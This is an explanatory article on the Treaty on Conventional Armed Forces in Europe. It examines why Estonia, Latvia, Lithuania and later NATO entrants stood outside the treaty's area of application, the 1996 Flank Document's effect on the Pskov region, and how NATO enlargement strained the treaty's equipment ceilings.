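# The Baltic states and other NATO members outside the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

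## What did the CFE Treaty limit, and on whose territory?

The sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It entered into force in 1992 and capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that its members could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The caps applied only on the territory of states that belonged to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty's area in 1991, when they regained their independence from the Soviet Union. They were still outside it when they joined NATO in 2004, so the alliance gained territory on Russia's border where the treaty set no limits.

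### Five kinds of weapon, two groups of states

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* was meant to prevent a sudden offensive by massed armour. In its preamble, the signatories undertook to eliminate "the capability for launching surprise attack and for initiating large-scale offensive action". They limited the five kinds of weapon that such an offensive would need, usually called treaty-limited equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The definitions for ground weapons rest largely on features that an inspector can check. For example, a battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and artillery starts at a calibre of 100 millimetres. Armoured combat vehicles include troop carriers as well as infantry fighting vehicles with a cannon.

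The treaty's main limits, set in 1990, applied to two groups of states, the members of NATO and those of the Warsaw Pact. Each group could hold 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, which its members divided among themselves. Only 16,500 of the 20,000 tanks could be with active units. The rest had to be kept in fenced storage sites with no more than three gates, and the owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing anything, apart from a small allowance for repairs. A further rule, which in practice concerned the Soviet Union, limited any single state to about a third of all the equipment in the area, which for tanks meant 13,300.

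Besides limiting each group's total, the treaty divided the map into zones so that neither group could mass its permitted tanks in one place. In the innermost zone, which ran from the Low Countries through Germany to Poland and Hungary, each group could keep 7,500 tanks in active units. A larger zone around it, with a limit of 10,300, took in several Soviet military districts, including the Baltic Military District, which covered Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In 1990, the treaty therefore applied to Baltic territory as part of the Soviet Union.

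The flank zone covered the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, made up of Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Romania, Greece, part of Turkey, and the Soviet military districts around Leningrad, Odessa and the Caucasus. Each group could keep up to 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units there. It could temporarily send in another 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces, but no more than a third of these (153, 241 and 140 respectively) could go to any one country. The negotiators used those three figures again in 1999.

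### How the members checked one another

Each state bound by the treaty, called a State Party, had to tell all the others what equipment it held and where, and let their inspectors in to count it. The 1999 revision of the treaty kept and extended this system. Every 15 December each state would report the structure of its forces down to the brigade or regiment, with the location and holdings of each unit and the geographic coordinates of each site. Each quarter it would also report the tanks, armoured vehicles and guns actually present on each country's territory. The host could not refuse inspections of declared sites, up to a yearly quota equal to 20 percent of the units and depots it had listed. Inspectors could also ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse such a search, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that no equipment limited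 by the treaty was there. The Joint Consultative Group, a standing body in Vienna where every State Party had a seat, dealt with questions about compliance and decided by consensus.

When the members reviewed the treaty in May 1996, they reported that they had eliminated more than 58,000 pieces of equipment and carried out more than 2,500 inspections. Coverage was imperfect even where the treaty applied. The members also reported that some states had not finished their reductions, and that the territory of some members held equipment that nobody had accounted for and no government controlled.

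### From group ceilings to national and territorial ceilings

By then the two groups no longer matched the politics of Europe. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991, and by March 1999 three of its former members, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, were in NATO, although the treaty still placed them in the eastern group. A second weakness was that the 1990 limits applied to groups and zones, so no country had a fixed maximum for the equipment on its territory. Thirty states, a number increased by the break-up of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, signed a revision known to diplomats as the adapted treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. Its terms are in the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the wider security body within whose framework the talks took place. The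 adapted treaty never entered into force because NATO's members withheld ratification. It still matters here because it was the version that outside states could have joined and that Russia and NATO argued over.

The adapted treaty replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ceilings. A national ceiling is the most equipment a state may own anywhere in the treaty area, and it covers all five categories. A territorial ceiling is the most equipment that may be on a state's territory, whoever owns it, and it covers tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, but not aircraft or helicopters. The United States and Canada have only national ceilings because they have no territory in the treaty area.

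| Category | Group ceiling, 1990 (each group) | Poland, national ceiling, 1999 | Poland, territorial ceiling, 1999 | United States, national ceiling, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 1,730 | 1,730 | 1,812 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 3,037 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 1,610 | 1,610 | 1,553 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 460 | none | 784 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 130 | none | 396 |

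Poland's national and territorial ceilings for tanks were the same, so foreign tanks could be based there permanently only to the extent that Poland kept fewer of its own. Germany's national ceiling was 3,444 tanks and its territorial ceiling 4,704, which left room for 1,260 foreign tanks even if Germany used its whole national allowance. Luxembourg could own no tanks but could host 143. A state that wanted a higher ceiling had to find another willing to lower its own by the same amount. For anything beyond a modest increase every five years, it also needed the consent of all the members.

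The flank zone survived in a different form. Russia could keep no more than 1,300 of its 6,350 permitted tanks in an area covering most of the Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts. The Leningrad district borders Estonia, but the negotiators exempted the Pskov region, which borders both Estonia and Latvia, from this limit. Tanks there still counted towards Russia's total.

### The area of application

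Every limit described so far applies only "within the area of application". The 1990 treaty defines that area as "the entire land territory of the States Parties in Europe" from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands but excluding a strip of south-eastern Turkey. The OSCE text of 1999 uses the same words, but its sentence about the Soviet Union now refers to "the Republic of Kazakhstan and the Russian Federation" instead.

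The area of application covers only the land "of the States Parties" between the Atlantic and the Urals, so it depends on which states are members. The 1990 list of members included the Soviet Union, which brought the Baltic Military District into the area. The 1999 list includes eight former Soviet republics, but not Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. Their territory is therefore outside the area, although no sentence in the adapted treaty excludes it.

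A treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it, so Estonia's own tanks would have been free of limits under any wording. The definition also exempts member states' forces from the treaty's limits whenever they are on Estonian soil. The signatories could have agreed to limit their own equipment anywhere in Europe, and an American tank in Tallinn would then have counted like one in Warsaw. Instead, they limited only equipment on members' territory. That choice created the coverage gap, the land near the States Parties where no treaty limit, notification or inspection applied.

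### The same force in Poland and in Estonia

Suppose the adapted treaty is in force, Estonia is in NATO but outside the treaty, and the United States sends 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces across the Atlantic. That is the basic size of a "temporary deployment", which the adapted treaty allows to exceed a territorial ceiling for a limited time.

In Poland the force counts towards both kinds of ceiling. The American national ceiling limits the United States to 1,812 tanks in the whole treaty area, including those in this force. The Polish territorial ceiling covers the force together with Poland's own equipment. If Poland already has no more than 1,577 tanks, 1,909 armoured combat vehicles and 1,470 guns on its territory, the force fits. Poland then notifies the other members that it is letting the United States use the spare room under its ceiling. The arrival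 also requires a notification within five working days, because it changes the number of tanks in the country by more than 30.

If Poland already holds its full allowance, the arrival takes the number of tanks on its soil to 1,883, 153 over the ceiling. The adapted treaty permits this if Poland has given its explicit consent in advance. By the day the ceiling is exceeded, both governments must tell all the other members how much equipment is involved and where it is going, and Poland must also state the purpose and expected length of the operation. Within 21 days, they must supply coordinates and unit names, and the Joint Consultative Group must have a written explanation. Updates follow every 90 days for as long as the excess lasts.

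Inspectors may come from day 30, again from day 90 and from day 180, and then once every 90 days. Poland must admit them and pay for the visits. A team has up to 72 hours to search an area of up to 10,000 square kilometres, and it may not include Poles or Americans. The only equipment exempt is that which its owner has declared at that location in the first data exchange under the adapted treaty and in every annual exchange since. In exceptional circumstances the force may be up to three times as large, but if it exceeds the basic figures, the Netherlands, which administers the treaty, must convene a conference of all the members within seven days.

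If the same force went to Estonia instead, there would be no Estonian territorial ceiling for it to exceed. The equipment would not count towards the American national ceiling either, since that limits only what the United States holds inside the treaty area. The treaty would require no notification of the deployment, and inspectors would have no right of entry, because the right to inspect also ends at the edge of the area. If the ships sailed straight to an Estonian port, the United States would not have to report anything to the other members under the treaty. This would be true for any number of tanks, including 1,530.

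Forces that travel overland may have to be reported and counted. An American force that lands in Germany and continues through Poland is in transit if its origin and destination are both outside the treaty area. If it crosses the area within seven days, it counts towards no ceiling and needs no notification. If it takes longer, it must be reported and counts towards the American national ceiling, but it remains exempt from the territorial ceilings of the countries it crosses for up to 42 days in total and 21 in any one country. For equipment bound for a destination outside the area, the adapted treaty adds that "there shall be no numerical limit".

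The rules on equipment that leaves the area matter if the tanks come from an American base in Germany. The United States would have to report their transit through Poland, as well as any loss of a tenth or more of their unit's tanks. Once a year it would also report how many tanks had left the area and their last location in it. It would not have to report where they went, because under the OSCE text, if the destination is outside the area, "only that fact shall be noted". The other members would learn that 153 tanks had crossed Poland and left the area, but would have to discover by satellite or other means that they were now in Estonia. Equipment that left for an exercise and returned within seven days would not appear even in the annual figures.

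A member alarmed by such a build-up could raise "possible circumvention" in the Joint Consultative Group, although a single objection there could block a decision. It could also withdraw under a specific right in the 1990 treaty, which the adaptation did not change. That right applies if another member adds tanks, guns or aircraft that the limits do not cover, because of their type or location, in such numbers that they pose "an obvious threat to the balance of forces" in the area. Neither step would have limited the force in Estonia. The Vienna Document, a separate set of OSCE measures covering the whole of Europe, provided for some notifications and visits in the Baltic states but set no limits on equipment.

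### Which new NATO members were inside the area

Sixteen states joined NATO between 1999 and 2024. Six were already parties to the CFE Treaty, which did not apply to the territory of the other ten.

| Joined NATO | States | Status under the CFE Treaty on joining |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | States Parties |
| March 2004 | Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia | States Parties |
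| March 2004 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia | Outside |
| April 2009 | Albania, Croatia | Outside |
| June 2017 | Montenegro | Outside |
| March 2020 | North Macedonia | Outside |
| April 2023 | Finland | Outside |
| March 2024 | Sweden | Outside; Russia had withdrawn from the treaty in November 2023 |

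## Why did the Baltic states stand outside the treaty, and what did it cost them?

The Soviet Union governed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania when it signed the CFE Treaty on 19 November 1990, and it declared the weapons it kept there along with the rest of its forces. A US Defense Department table based on Soviet data, reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists website, lists 777 tanks, 2,375 armoured combat vehicles, 519 artillery pieces, 382 combat aircraft and 33 attack helicopters in the three republics, a total of 4,086 weapons. Nearly three-quarters of them were in Lithuania.

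By the autumn of 1991, after the failed coup in Moscow that August, all three countries were independent. The Soviet army was still on their territory, and the treaty was not in force because most of its 22 signatories had not yet ratified it. The Soviet Union had to cut almost 23,500 pieces of equipment. If the treaty's area of application had simply shrunk to exclude the Baltic states, the equipment there would have dropped out of the calculation, which could have reduced that figure by about a sixth. The Soviet Union could also have moved surplus weapons from Russia to its Baltic bases, where no limit would have applied.

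Western governments had a recent reason to worry about this, because Soviet officials had already tried to keep the equipment of naval infantry and some other units out of the count. The United States called that a clear violation, and the US government did not send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union had settled the matter with binding commitments on 14 June 1991. On 8 October Sam Nunn and John Warner, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the State Department whether Soviet weapons at the Baltic bases would still count, whether inspectors could see them, and which government would receive the inspectors. By the time the State Department answered on 22 October, the signatories had settled most of these questions in Vienna. The committee's hearing record, *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (1991), includes the letter and the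 replies.

### The statement of 18 October 1991

The parties did so through a statement by the chairman of the Joint Consultative Group. In its first clause, they acknowledged that "in view of the sovereignty of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania" the area of application did not include those countries' territories. The parties did not have to amend the treaty, because Baltic territory dropped out of the area once they accepted that it was not Soviet.

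In the second clause, the Soviet Union declared that every provision of the treaty would apply to all its equipment on Baltic territory that fell within the treaty's categories. It would report this equipment as part of its own holdings and include it when calculating the cuts it owed. The declaration covered any such equipment present in the three countries "on or after 19 November 1990", so weapons that had left since the signature still counted towards the cuts, as would any that arrived later. The declaration was legally binding for as long as the treaty lasted.

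In the third clause, the other 21 signatories declared that they too would treat the Soviet equipment as subject to the treaty and to the June commitments. This turned a Soviet promise into an agreement among all 22. None of the 21 made a similar promise about its own equipment. Such a promise must have seemed unnecessary at the time, since no NATO country had forces in the Baltic states.

In the fourth clause, the parties acknowledged that inspecting Soviet equipment in the three countries would require "the consent and cooperation of those States". The closing paragraph describes the document as a legally binding agreement that would not set a precedent.

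If the Soviet Union had then moved 500 tanks from Leningrad to a base in Estonia, the tanks would have left the area of application but still counted toward the Soviet total, so the move would not have made room for more tanks elsewhere. The State Department told the senators that equipment in the Baltic states would count against the eastern group's ceilings and sub-ceilings and against the separate limit on any single country's share. The Soviet Union could therefore make neither of the two gains described above.

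Access for inspectors was less certain because the Baltic governments had made no commitments. The Soviet Union had promised to meet the obligations of a state with forces stationed abroad, but the State Department said it could not predict what obligations the Baltic governments would accept. In early talks, they seemed willing to let inspectors see any Soviet equipment still there once the treaty was in force. They had little reason to refuse, since they wanted the Soviet forces out and the inspectors would be counting what remained.

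The undertaking applied to equipment because the Soviet Union owned it, so it could cover equipment outside the treaty's area of application. No such rule covered American or German equipment when the Baltic states joined NATO in 2004.

Russia took over the Soviet forces in the Baltic states when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. In June 1993 Clinton (1993) was still assuring the Baltic presidents that the United States was working for a rapid withdrawal from all three countries, and Russia withdrew its troops by 1994. Equipment that went to European Russia was back inside the treaty's area and counted under the ordinary rules, so the undertaking no longer applied to anything. It remained in force, however, because it was to last as long as the treaty. If Russia inherited it along with the other Soviet obligations, a Russian tank sent back to Estonia in 2005 would still have counted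 against Russia's limits.

### Who took the Baltic states out?

The chairman's statement records no action by the three Baltic governments. The signatories acknowledged a fact about their own treaty, and the State Department confirmed that the agreement involved only the signatories. However, Lachowski (2002) writes in *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI) that the three states "formally dissociated themselves" from the treaty that month.

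These accounts are compatible if they describe two separate decisions. The 22 signatories had to decide what their treaty covered now that Soviet rule had ended, and they needed no Baltic signature for that. The Baltic governments had to decide whether to join the treaty themselves, and Nunn and Warner's letter of 8 October already allowed that they might not. British officials visited Estonia in mid-October to discuss the treaty, among other things, and in December a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that accession was for the Baltic states to decide, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 1991).

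In practice, the Baltic states had less choice than the minister's answer suggests. Lachowski notes that the 1990 treaty was a bargain between two blocs and had no clause allowing other states to join. The Baltic states would have needed the agreement of the existing signatories, as eight other former Soviet republics did when they became parties in 1992. Those eight divided the Soviet Union's weapons allowance among themselves at Tashkent that May, and the Baltic states received no share.

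According to Lachowski, the Baltic states stayed out because they feared that taking part would legitimise a prolonged Soviet military and political presence. The fear is understandable, because the treaty distinguishes between a state that stations forces abroad and the state that hosts them, and gives each of them duties during an inspection. If Estonia had joined in 1991, it would have become the official host of an army it was trying to remove. It would probably also have entered as a member of the eastern group, alongside the Soviet Union.

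Though Lachowski does not give this reason, the Baltic governments may also have stayed out because joining as heirs to Soviet obligations would have fitted badly with their view that their countries were the same states that had existed before the war. The White House's declassified *Memorandum of Conversation* (1996) records a meeting at which the Estonian president, Lennart Meri, was still complaining to Bill Clinton that Russia would not accept this view.

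Joining would have given the Baltic states one more legal argument for a Russian withdrawal, because the treaty did not allow a member to station forces on another member's territory without its permission. It is doubtful that this argument would have helped much. Georgia and Moldova were members, and NATO governments were still pressing Russia over its forces and weapons there in 2002, eight years after Russian troops had left the Baltic states. These countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that staying out was wise, but it gives little reason to think that membership would have brought an earlier withdrawal.

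The signatories would not have let every former Soviet republic leave so easily. The State Department told the senators that it "almost certainly would be necessary" for an independent Ukraine or Belarus to join if it kept significant amounts of equipment. If a militarily significant new state refused, the United States might even consider whether circumstances had changed enough to justify its own withdrawal. The Baltic states had almost no heavy weapons of their own, and the Soviet undertaking covered the heavy weapons that mattered, so their absence did little harm to the treaty's members in 1991.

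### Protected by limits they had not accepted

For the next few years the arrangement looked favourable to Estonia and Latvia, because the flank zone's tighter limits applied to the Leningrad Military District on their eastern border. According to Slocombe, a US Defense Department official who testified to the Senate in April 1997, the negotiators had set these limits mainly for Norway and Turkey, which feared that Soviet forces leaving Central Europe would reappear near their borders. Estonia and Latvia benefited without having asked for the limits or accepted any in return. Lithuania gained less because it borders Russia only at the Kaliningrad region, which was outside the flank zone.

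The Baltic states gained little from being free of the treaty's limits. Lachowski describes their armed forces as almost non-existent beside the Russian units near their borders, so a ceiling at any reasonable level would not have constrained them. But staying out deprived them of the Russian data and the inspection rights that members had.

The protection was also weaker than the treaty's limits imply, because Russia was exceeding them. After the division at Tashkent, Russia could have 580 armoured combat vehicles with active units in the flank zone and another 800 in storage. The White House's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997) gives 4,397 as the number Russia reported there in January 1996, more than three times what it was allowed. The members later made that number the interim limit for the same area. Russia was fighting a war in Chechnya, at the southern end of the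 zone, and its main complaint concerned the south.

Estonia and Latvia were still affected. While the members were discussing what to do, Russia announced that it would keep large combat-ready forces in the Pskov region, which borders both countries. Latvia's foreign ministry rejected the technical reasons Russia gave, according to *Compliance Roundup*, an item in the daily news bulletin of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Estonia had no seat in the body where the members were discussing the treaty, so Meri urged the US defence secretary and the French president to uphold it.

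### From 180 vehicles to 600

The 30 members agreed on a solution, known as the Flank Document, at their review conference in Vienna on 31 May 1996. It is an annex to the CFE States Parties' *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996) and entered into force on 15 May 1997. The members kept the flank zone's numerical limits but made the zone smaller, so that Russia could keep more equipment in the regions they had removed. All of these regions except Pskov were in the south.

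| Russian ground equipment allowed | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flank zone, active units, 1992 | 700 | 580 | 1,280 |
| Original flank zone, storage sites, 1992 | 600 | 800 | 400 |
| Same area under the Flank Document, from 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Pskov oblast alone under the Flank Document | no separate limit | 600 | no separate limit |

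The Flank Document raised the limit on armoured combat vehicles in Pskov to 600. The previous limit was 180, according to Lachowski and Baltic officials at the time. Russia could now keep more of these vehicles in Pskov than its active units had previously been allowed in the entire flank zone.

Vehicles in Pskov no longer counted toward the flank limit, so Russia could also station more vehicles in the rest of the Leningrad district, which borders Estonia further north.

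The US government presented the cap of 600 as a safeguard. It argued that once Pskov left the flank zone, the looser limits of the neighbouring zone would apply there, and a separate cap would prevent an excessive concentration of vehicles. It also pointed out that Russia's total allowance in the treaty area had not grown. Both points are correct, but they do not answer the complaint of the Baltic governments, which were comparing 600 with the previous limit rather than with no separate cap.

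The Flank Document required more openness from Russia. Russia had to report on the whole of the original flank zone every six months instead of every year, and accept up to ten additional inspections a year in the regions removed from the zone, including Pskov. Only treaty members had the right to these reports and inspections, so Estonia and Latvia, whose border was affected, could learn the results only if a member chose to share them.

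### No vote

The Flank Document needed the approval of all 30 members, so Iceland or Luxembourg could have blocked it, but Estonia had no veto because it was outside the treaty. Even as a member, a country as small as Estonia might have found a veto hard to use. Russian officers had threatened to urge their government to leave the treaty if it did not get relief, and Estonia would have had to answer for that risk to the governments whose support it wanted. But members also had influence during the negotiation. Slocombe said that, among its allies, the United States had consulted most intensively with Turkey and Norway, and that it had rejected a Russian proposal to suspend important provisions in the south partly because of the danger to Turkey.

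Accounts differ on whether anyone consulted the Baltic states. Slocombe told the Senate that the United States had consulted them. A senior Estonian official said at the beginning of June 1996 that the countries concerned had not been consulted, which he found "disappointing". He added that the United States had assured Estonia of a limit of 300, half the number in the final text, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Estonia Concerned Over CFE Treaty Changes* (1996). (The bulletin gives the figures as tanks, but the limit applied to armoured combat vehicles.) If he was right about the assurance, there had been some contact but the figure changed during the negotiations, which would explain how both sides could believe their own version.

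Latvian and Lithuanian officials also said that nobody had consulted them. They worried that their countries would now look unprotected, which could harm their chances of joining NATO, the Jamestown Foundation reported. Latvia's foreign minister, Valdis Birkavs, was more resigned. In remarks that Lachowski quotes, he said that the Baltic states were "to some extent sacrificed for the benefit of general interest", but that their situation would be worse if the treaty collapsed. The three prime ministers issued a joint statement of concern in mid-June.

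On 25 June the three presidents met Clinton in Washington. Guntis Ulmanis of Latvia said his country did not feel able to defend itself alone and that the changes to the treaty had not helped. Meri said he did not wish to dwell on the subject, since the treaty served the region's security and the members had already completed the changes. He asked instead for closer consultation and support for Baltic integration with the West. Clinton replied that the United States had made the best arrangements it could to keep the treaty in force, but he seemed to acknowledge the complaint when he added, "we understand the need to consult with you".

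Russia seems to have made little use of its extra allowance in Pskov, since Lachowski puts the number of armoured combat vehicles in the whole Leningrad district at 103 in 2002. But the Baltic states had lost a legal assurance about the future, and had learned that the treaty's members could change the rules on their border without them. Lachowski writes that the serious disadvantages of remaining outside "became apparent" in 1996. From then on, the three states followed the negotiations on the adapted treaty closely and used their contacts with individual members to try to make sure they could join it.

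### What the substitutes could show

The Baltic states could still learn about Russian forces through the Vienna Document's yearly exchanges of military information. Estonia, for example, could learn which Russian units were nearby and what major weapons they reported. But the Vienna Document set no limits, so Estonia could not treat any number of units or weapons as a violation. Estonia also did not get the CFE Treaty's more frequent reports on the flank zone or the additional inspections in Pskov.

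Some bilateral arrangements with Russia went further. Lithuania and Russia agreed, in diplomatic notes exchanged by their delegations in Vienna, that Lithuania would have access to information about military activities in Kaliningrad. This was valuable to Lithuania because Russia had far more tanks there than in the Leningrad district. But the agreement gave Estonia and Latvia no information about Pskov, and it did not limit the forces in Kaliningrad. Lachowski says the Baltic states saw such arrangements as a substitute for the CFE Treaty's verification.

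In September 1997, Lachowski writes, Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin proposed a set of measures for land and naval forces in the region in return for the Baltic states staying out of NATO. Members of the CFE Treaty received Russian data as a right, without having to give up an alliance. Being outside the treaty mattered again that December, when President Boris Yeltsin offered to reduce Russian forces in the region. The Baltic governments welcomed the offer but had to ask how large the cuts would be and where Russia would make them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Polite but Cautious Response in Baltic Capitals* reports that Estonia and Latvia wanted the cuts to include Pskov, and that Lithuania called for the demilitarisation of Kaliningrad.

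The Open Skies Treaty, which allows its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, came too late to help in the dispute over Pskov. Governments signed it in 1992, but it entered into force only in 2002, and the three Baltic states joined over the following years. Photographs from such a flight could show tanks parked in the open at a Russian base and any visible change since the previous flight, but not what was inside a closed building. The treaty also did not limit how many tanks Russia could have.

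## Which other new NATO members were covered, and which were not?

Besides the Baltic states, seven countries joined NATO without belonging to the CFE Treaty: Slovenia, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Finland and Sweden. As in Estonia, the treaty's limits did not apply to their territory.

The six other new members were all States Parties, so the treaty limited their forces. Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia joined in 2004. But the 1990 treaty had put all six in the eastern group with the Soviet Union, and it still counted them there after they joined NATO. In 2004, a Polish tank therefore counted towards the same limit of 20,000 tanks as a Russian one.

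The two problems had different consequences, though both could be described as NATO outgrowing the treaty. The number of tanks in Estonia could rise without limit and without notice. In Poland, the treaty limited the number of tanks and required notice of increases, and the other members knew roughly where each tank was, but the total for the alliance no longer had a limit. The States Parties could restore that limit by rewriting their own tables, whereas tanks in Estonia would be covered only if Estonia joined the treaty.

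### Adding up the tanks

*When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay 1998) explains that the treaty's drafters wrote of "groups of States Parties" because the Warsaw Pact was already dissolving and they could no longer call it an alliance. This wording allowed a country to change its alliance without changing its group, so NATO's enlargement did not undermine the treaty's legal basis. The arrangement was harder to defend politically, and one negotiator in Vienna called it "political science fiction".

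The effect shows up in the national ceilings of 1999, which Lachowski lists for all 30 signatories. The tank ceilings of NATO's 16 older members add up to 15,574. Those of the six entrants add another 6,850: 1,730 for Poland, 1,475 for Bulgaria, 1,375 for Romania, 957 for the Czech Republic, 835 for Hungary and 478 for Slovakia. The enlarged alliance could therefore have owned 22,424 tanks, 2,424 more than the 1990 treaty had allowed either of its two groups of states.

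These ceilings never took legal effect. The Arms Control Association (1999) put the limits actually in force at 22,664 tanks for NATO, including its first three new members. Those three accounted for 3,522, which implies that the 16 older members had claimed 19,142 of the 20,000 open to them. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia set their 1999 ceilings at their existing limits, so their combined limit of 3,328 tanks can be added to either total.

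| Tanks | 16 older members | With the 1999 entrants | With the 2004 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| National limits in force under the 1990 treaty | 19,142 | 22,664 | 25,992 |
| National ceilings signed in 1999 | 15,574 | 19,096 | 22,424 |
| Tanks actually held, 1 January 1999 | not listed separately | 16,540 | at most 19,868 |

The last figure is an upper bound, calculated on the assumption that Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia each had as many tanks as they were allowed and that the other 19 countries still had the number they had reported in 1999.

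The alliance's combined limits in force rose above 20,000 when the first three countries joined in March 1999. The group ceiling no longer limited the alliance, but nobody had broken it, because the western and eastern groups were each still within their own ceiling of 20,000.

The 1999 ceilings would have fixed this for tanks, but only until the next enlargement. NATO's older members gave up the right to 3,568 tanks, which made room for Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary with 904 to spare. The 2004 entrants needed 3,328. If the adapted treaty had capped the whole alliance at 20,000 tanks, as Russia wanted until July 1997, NATO's members would together have had to give up another 2,424 to admit them. Zellner and Dunay thought enlargement would probably have ended after the first round if the ceilings had to be shared out again each time.

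NATO's members actually owned far fewer tanks than they were allowed. Even on the most generous assumption, the alliance of 2004 would have had 132 fewer tanks than the 1990 treaty allowed its 16 original members. The excess was in the number of tanks governments were permitted to own, and they would have had to buy or bring in thousands more for it to become an excess in tanks they actually had.

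Armoured combat vehicles and artillery show much the same pattern. With all six entrants, the 1999 ceilings total 36,525 armoured combat vehicles and 23,137 artillery pieces, above the old group limits of 30,000 and 20,000. The ceilings for armoured combat vehicles already exceeded the old limit with only the first three entrants, at 31,742. Actual holdings were at most 29,968 armoured combat vehicles and 20,011 artillery pieces, so only artillery could have exceeded its old limit, by at most 11 pieces.

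A total for NATO alone also omits the eastern side's losses. When Poland joined NATO, its 1,730 tanks moved from the eastern total to NATO's. The 1999 ceilings of the eight former Soviet republics in the treaty add up to 13,150 tanks, so the balance on paper went from 20,000 tanks on each side to 22,424 for NATO and 13,150 for the eastern side. Even this comparison overstates the eastern side's strength, since it includes 4,080 Ukrainian tanks and 220 Georgian ones that Russia could not count on. Russia's own ceiling was 6,350. NATO's 16 older members could own more than twice that number without counting the new members, so correcting the groups could not have restored the balance of 1990.

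### What the first entrants promised

The adapted treaty replaced the groups with separate ceilings for each country. That solved the accounting problem, but Russia also wanted to know how many allied tanks could move east. NATO's first response, in February 1997, was to propose a "stability zone" in which territorial ceilings could not rise. It would have covered Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Belarus, most of Ukraine and Russia's Kaliningrad region.

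Almost every country inside the proposed zone disliked it. The Central European governments feared that it would make them a special class of member, but were reluctant to criticise NATO while it was deciding whether to admit them. Ukraine thought the zone looked like a buffer between NATO and Russia. Russia objected to including Kaliningrad because it thought the zone was meant to address Russian worries and should lie west of Russian territory.

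Meanwhile the United States was asking for more freedom to exceed the ceilings temporarily. Dunay and Zellner's *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty* describes a long dispute within NATO, in which Germany wanted firm limits on concentrations of forces and the United States wanted to keep its military options open. The American view largely prevailed. In the summer of 1998 NATO proposed the exceptional temporary deployment, which would let any country outside the flank zone exceed its ceiling by 459 tanks, three times as many as the basic temporary deployment. Kuznetsov, a Russian admiral, calculated that NATO could add up to 1,799 tanks, 4,142 armoured combat vehicles and 2,142 artillery pieces if it used every such provision at once in Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary.

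The parties settled the matter on 30 March 1999, less than three weeks after the three countries joined NATO. Russia accepted all of NATO's provisions for exceeding the ceilings, and in return the countries of Central Europe lowered those ceilings. The signatories attached these promises to the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999), which they adopted with the adapted treaty that November. The promises were political commitments and not part of the treaty.

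The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Belarus set their territorial ceilings equal to their national ones, which left no extra room for foreign equipment. These five countries, together with Germany and Ukraine, also promised not to use the treaty's general procedure for raising a territorial ceiling. Without that promise, Portugal could have lowered its ceiling by 100 tanks so that Poland could raise its own by 100. Because Germany was a long-standing NATO member, its participation made it harder to describe the freeze as a restriction on second-class members.

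The four Central European countries that were in NATO or hoping to join it went further and promised lower ceilings by the end of 2002 or 2003.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 957 to 795 | 1,367 to 1,252 | 767 to 657 | 387 |
| Hungary | 835 to 710 | 1,700 to 1,560 | 840 to 750 | 355 |
| Poland | 1,730 to 1,577 | 2,150 to 1,780 | 1,610 to 1,370 | 763 |
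| Slovakia | 478 to 323 | 683 to 643 | 383, unchanged | 195 |

The reductions add up to 1,700, the figure Dunay and Zellner report. If the United States had then based 153 tanks permanently in Poland, with the ceiling frozen at 1,577, the Polish army could have kept no more than 1,424 of its own.

Some of the cuts were smaller than they look. The Czech Republic was allowed 957 tanks, with 754 in active units and 203 in storage. Under the adapted treaty, a country could convert its storage allowance by giving up about four-fifths of it and moving the rest to active units. Converting all 203 would remove 162 and transfer 41, which gives the promised ceiling of 795. The country would have been allowed fewer tanks in total but 41 more in active units.

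All four countries also kept the right to receive exceptional deployments. Under its new ceiling, Poland could still have temporarily had 2,036 tanks on its territory (1,577 plus 459). Dunay therefore warns against exaggerating the importance of the freeze in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*. His joint article with Zellner is more favourable, concluding that the lower ceilings and the freeze offset a good half of the flexibility NATO had gained and brought the possible increase down to about the level Russia had called acceptable in October 1998. These judgements are compatible, because the freeze did little to stop a temporary reinforcement but made a permanent base harder for the host to accept.

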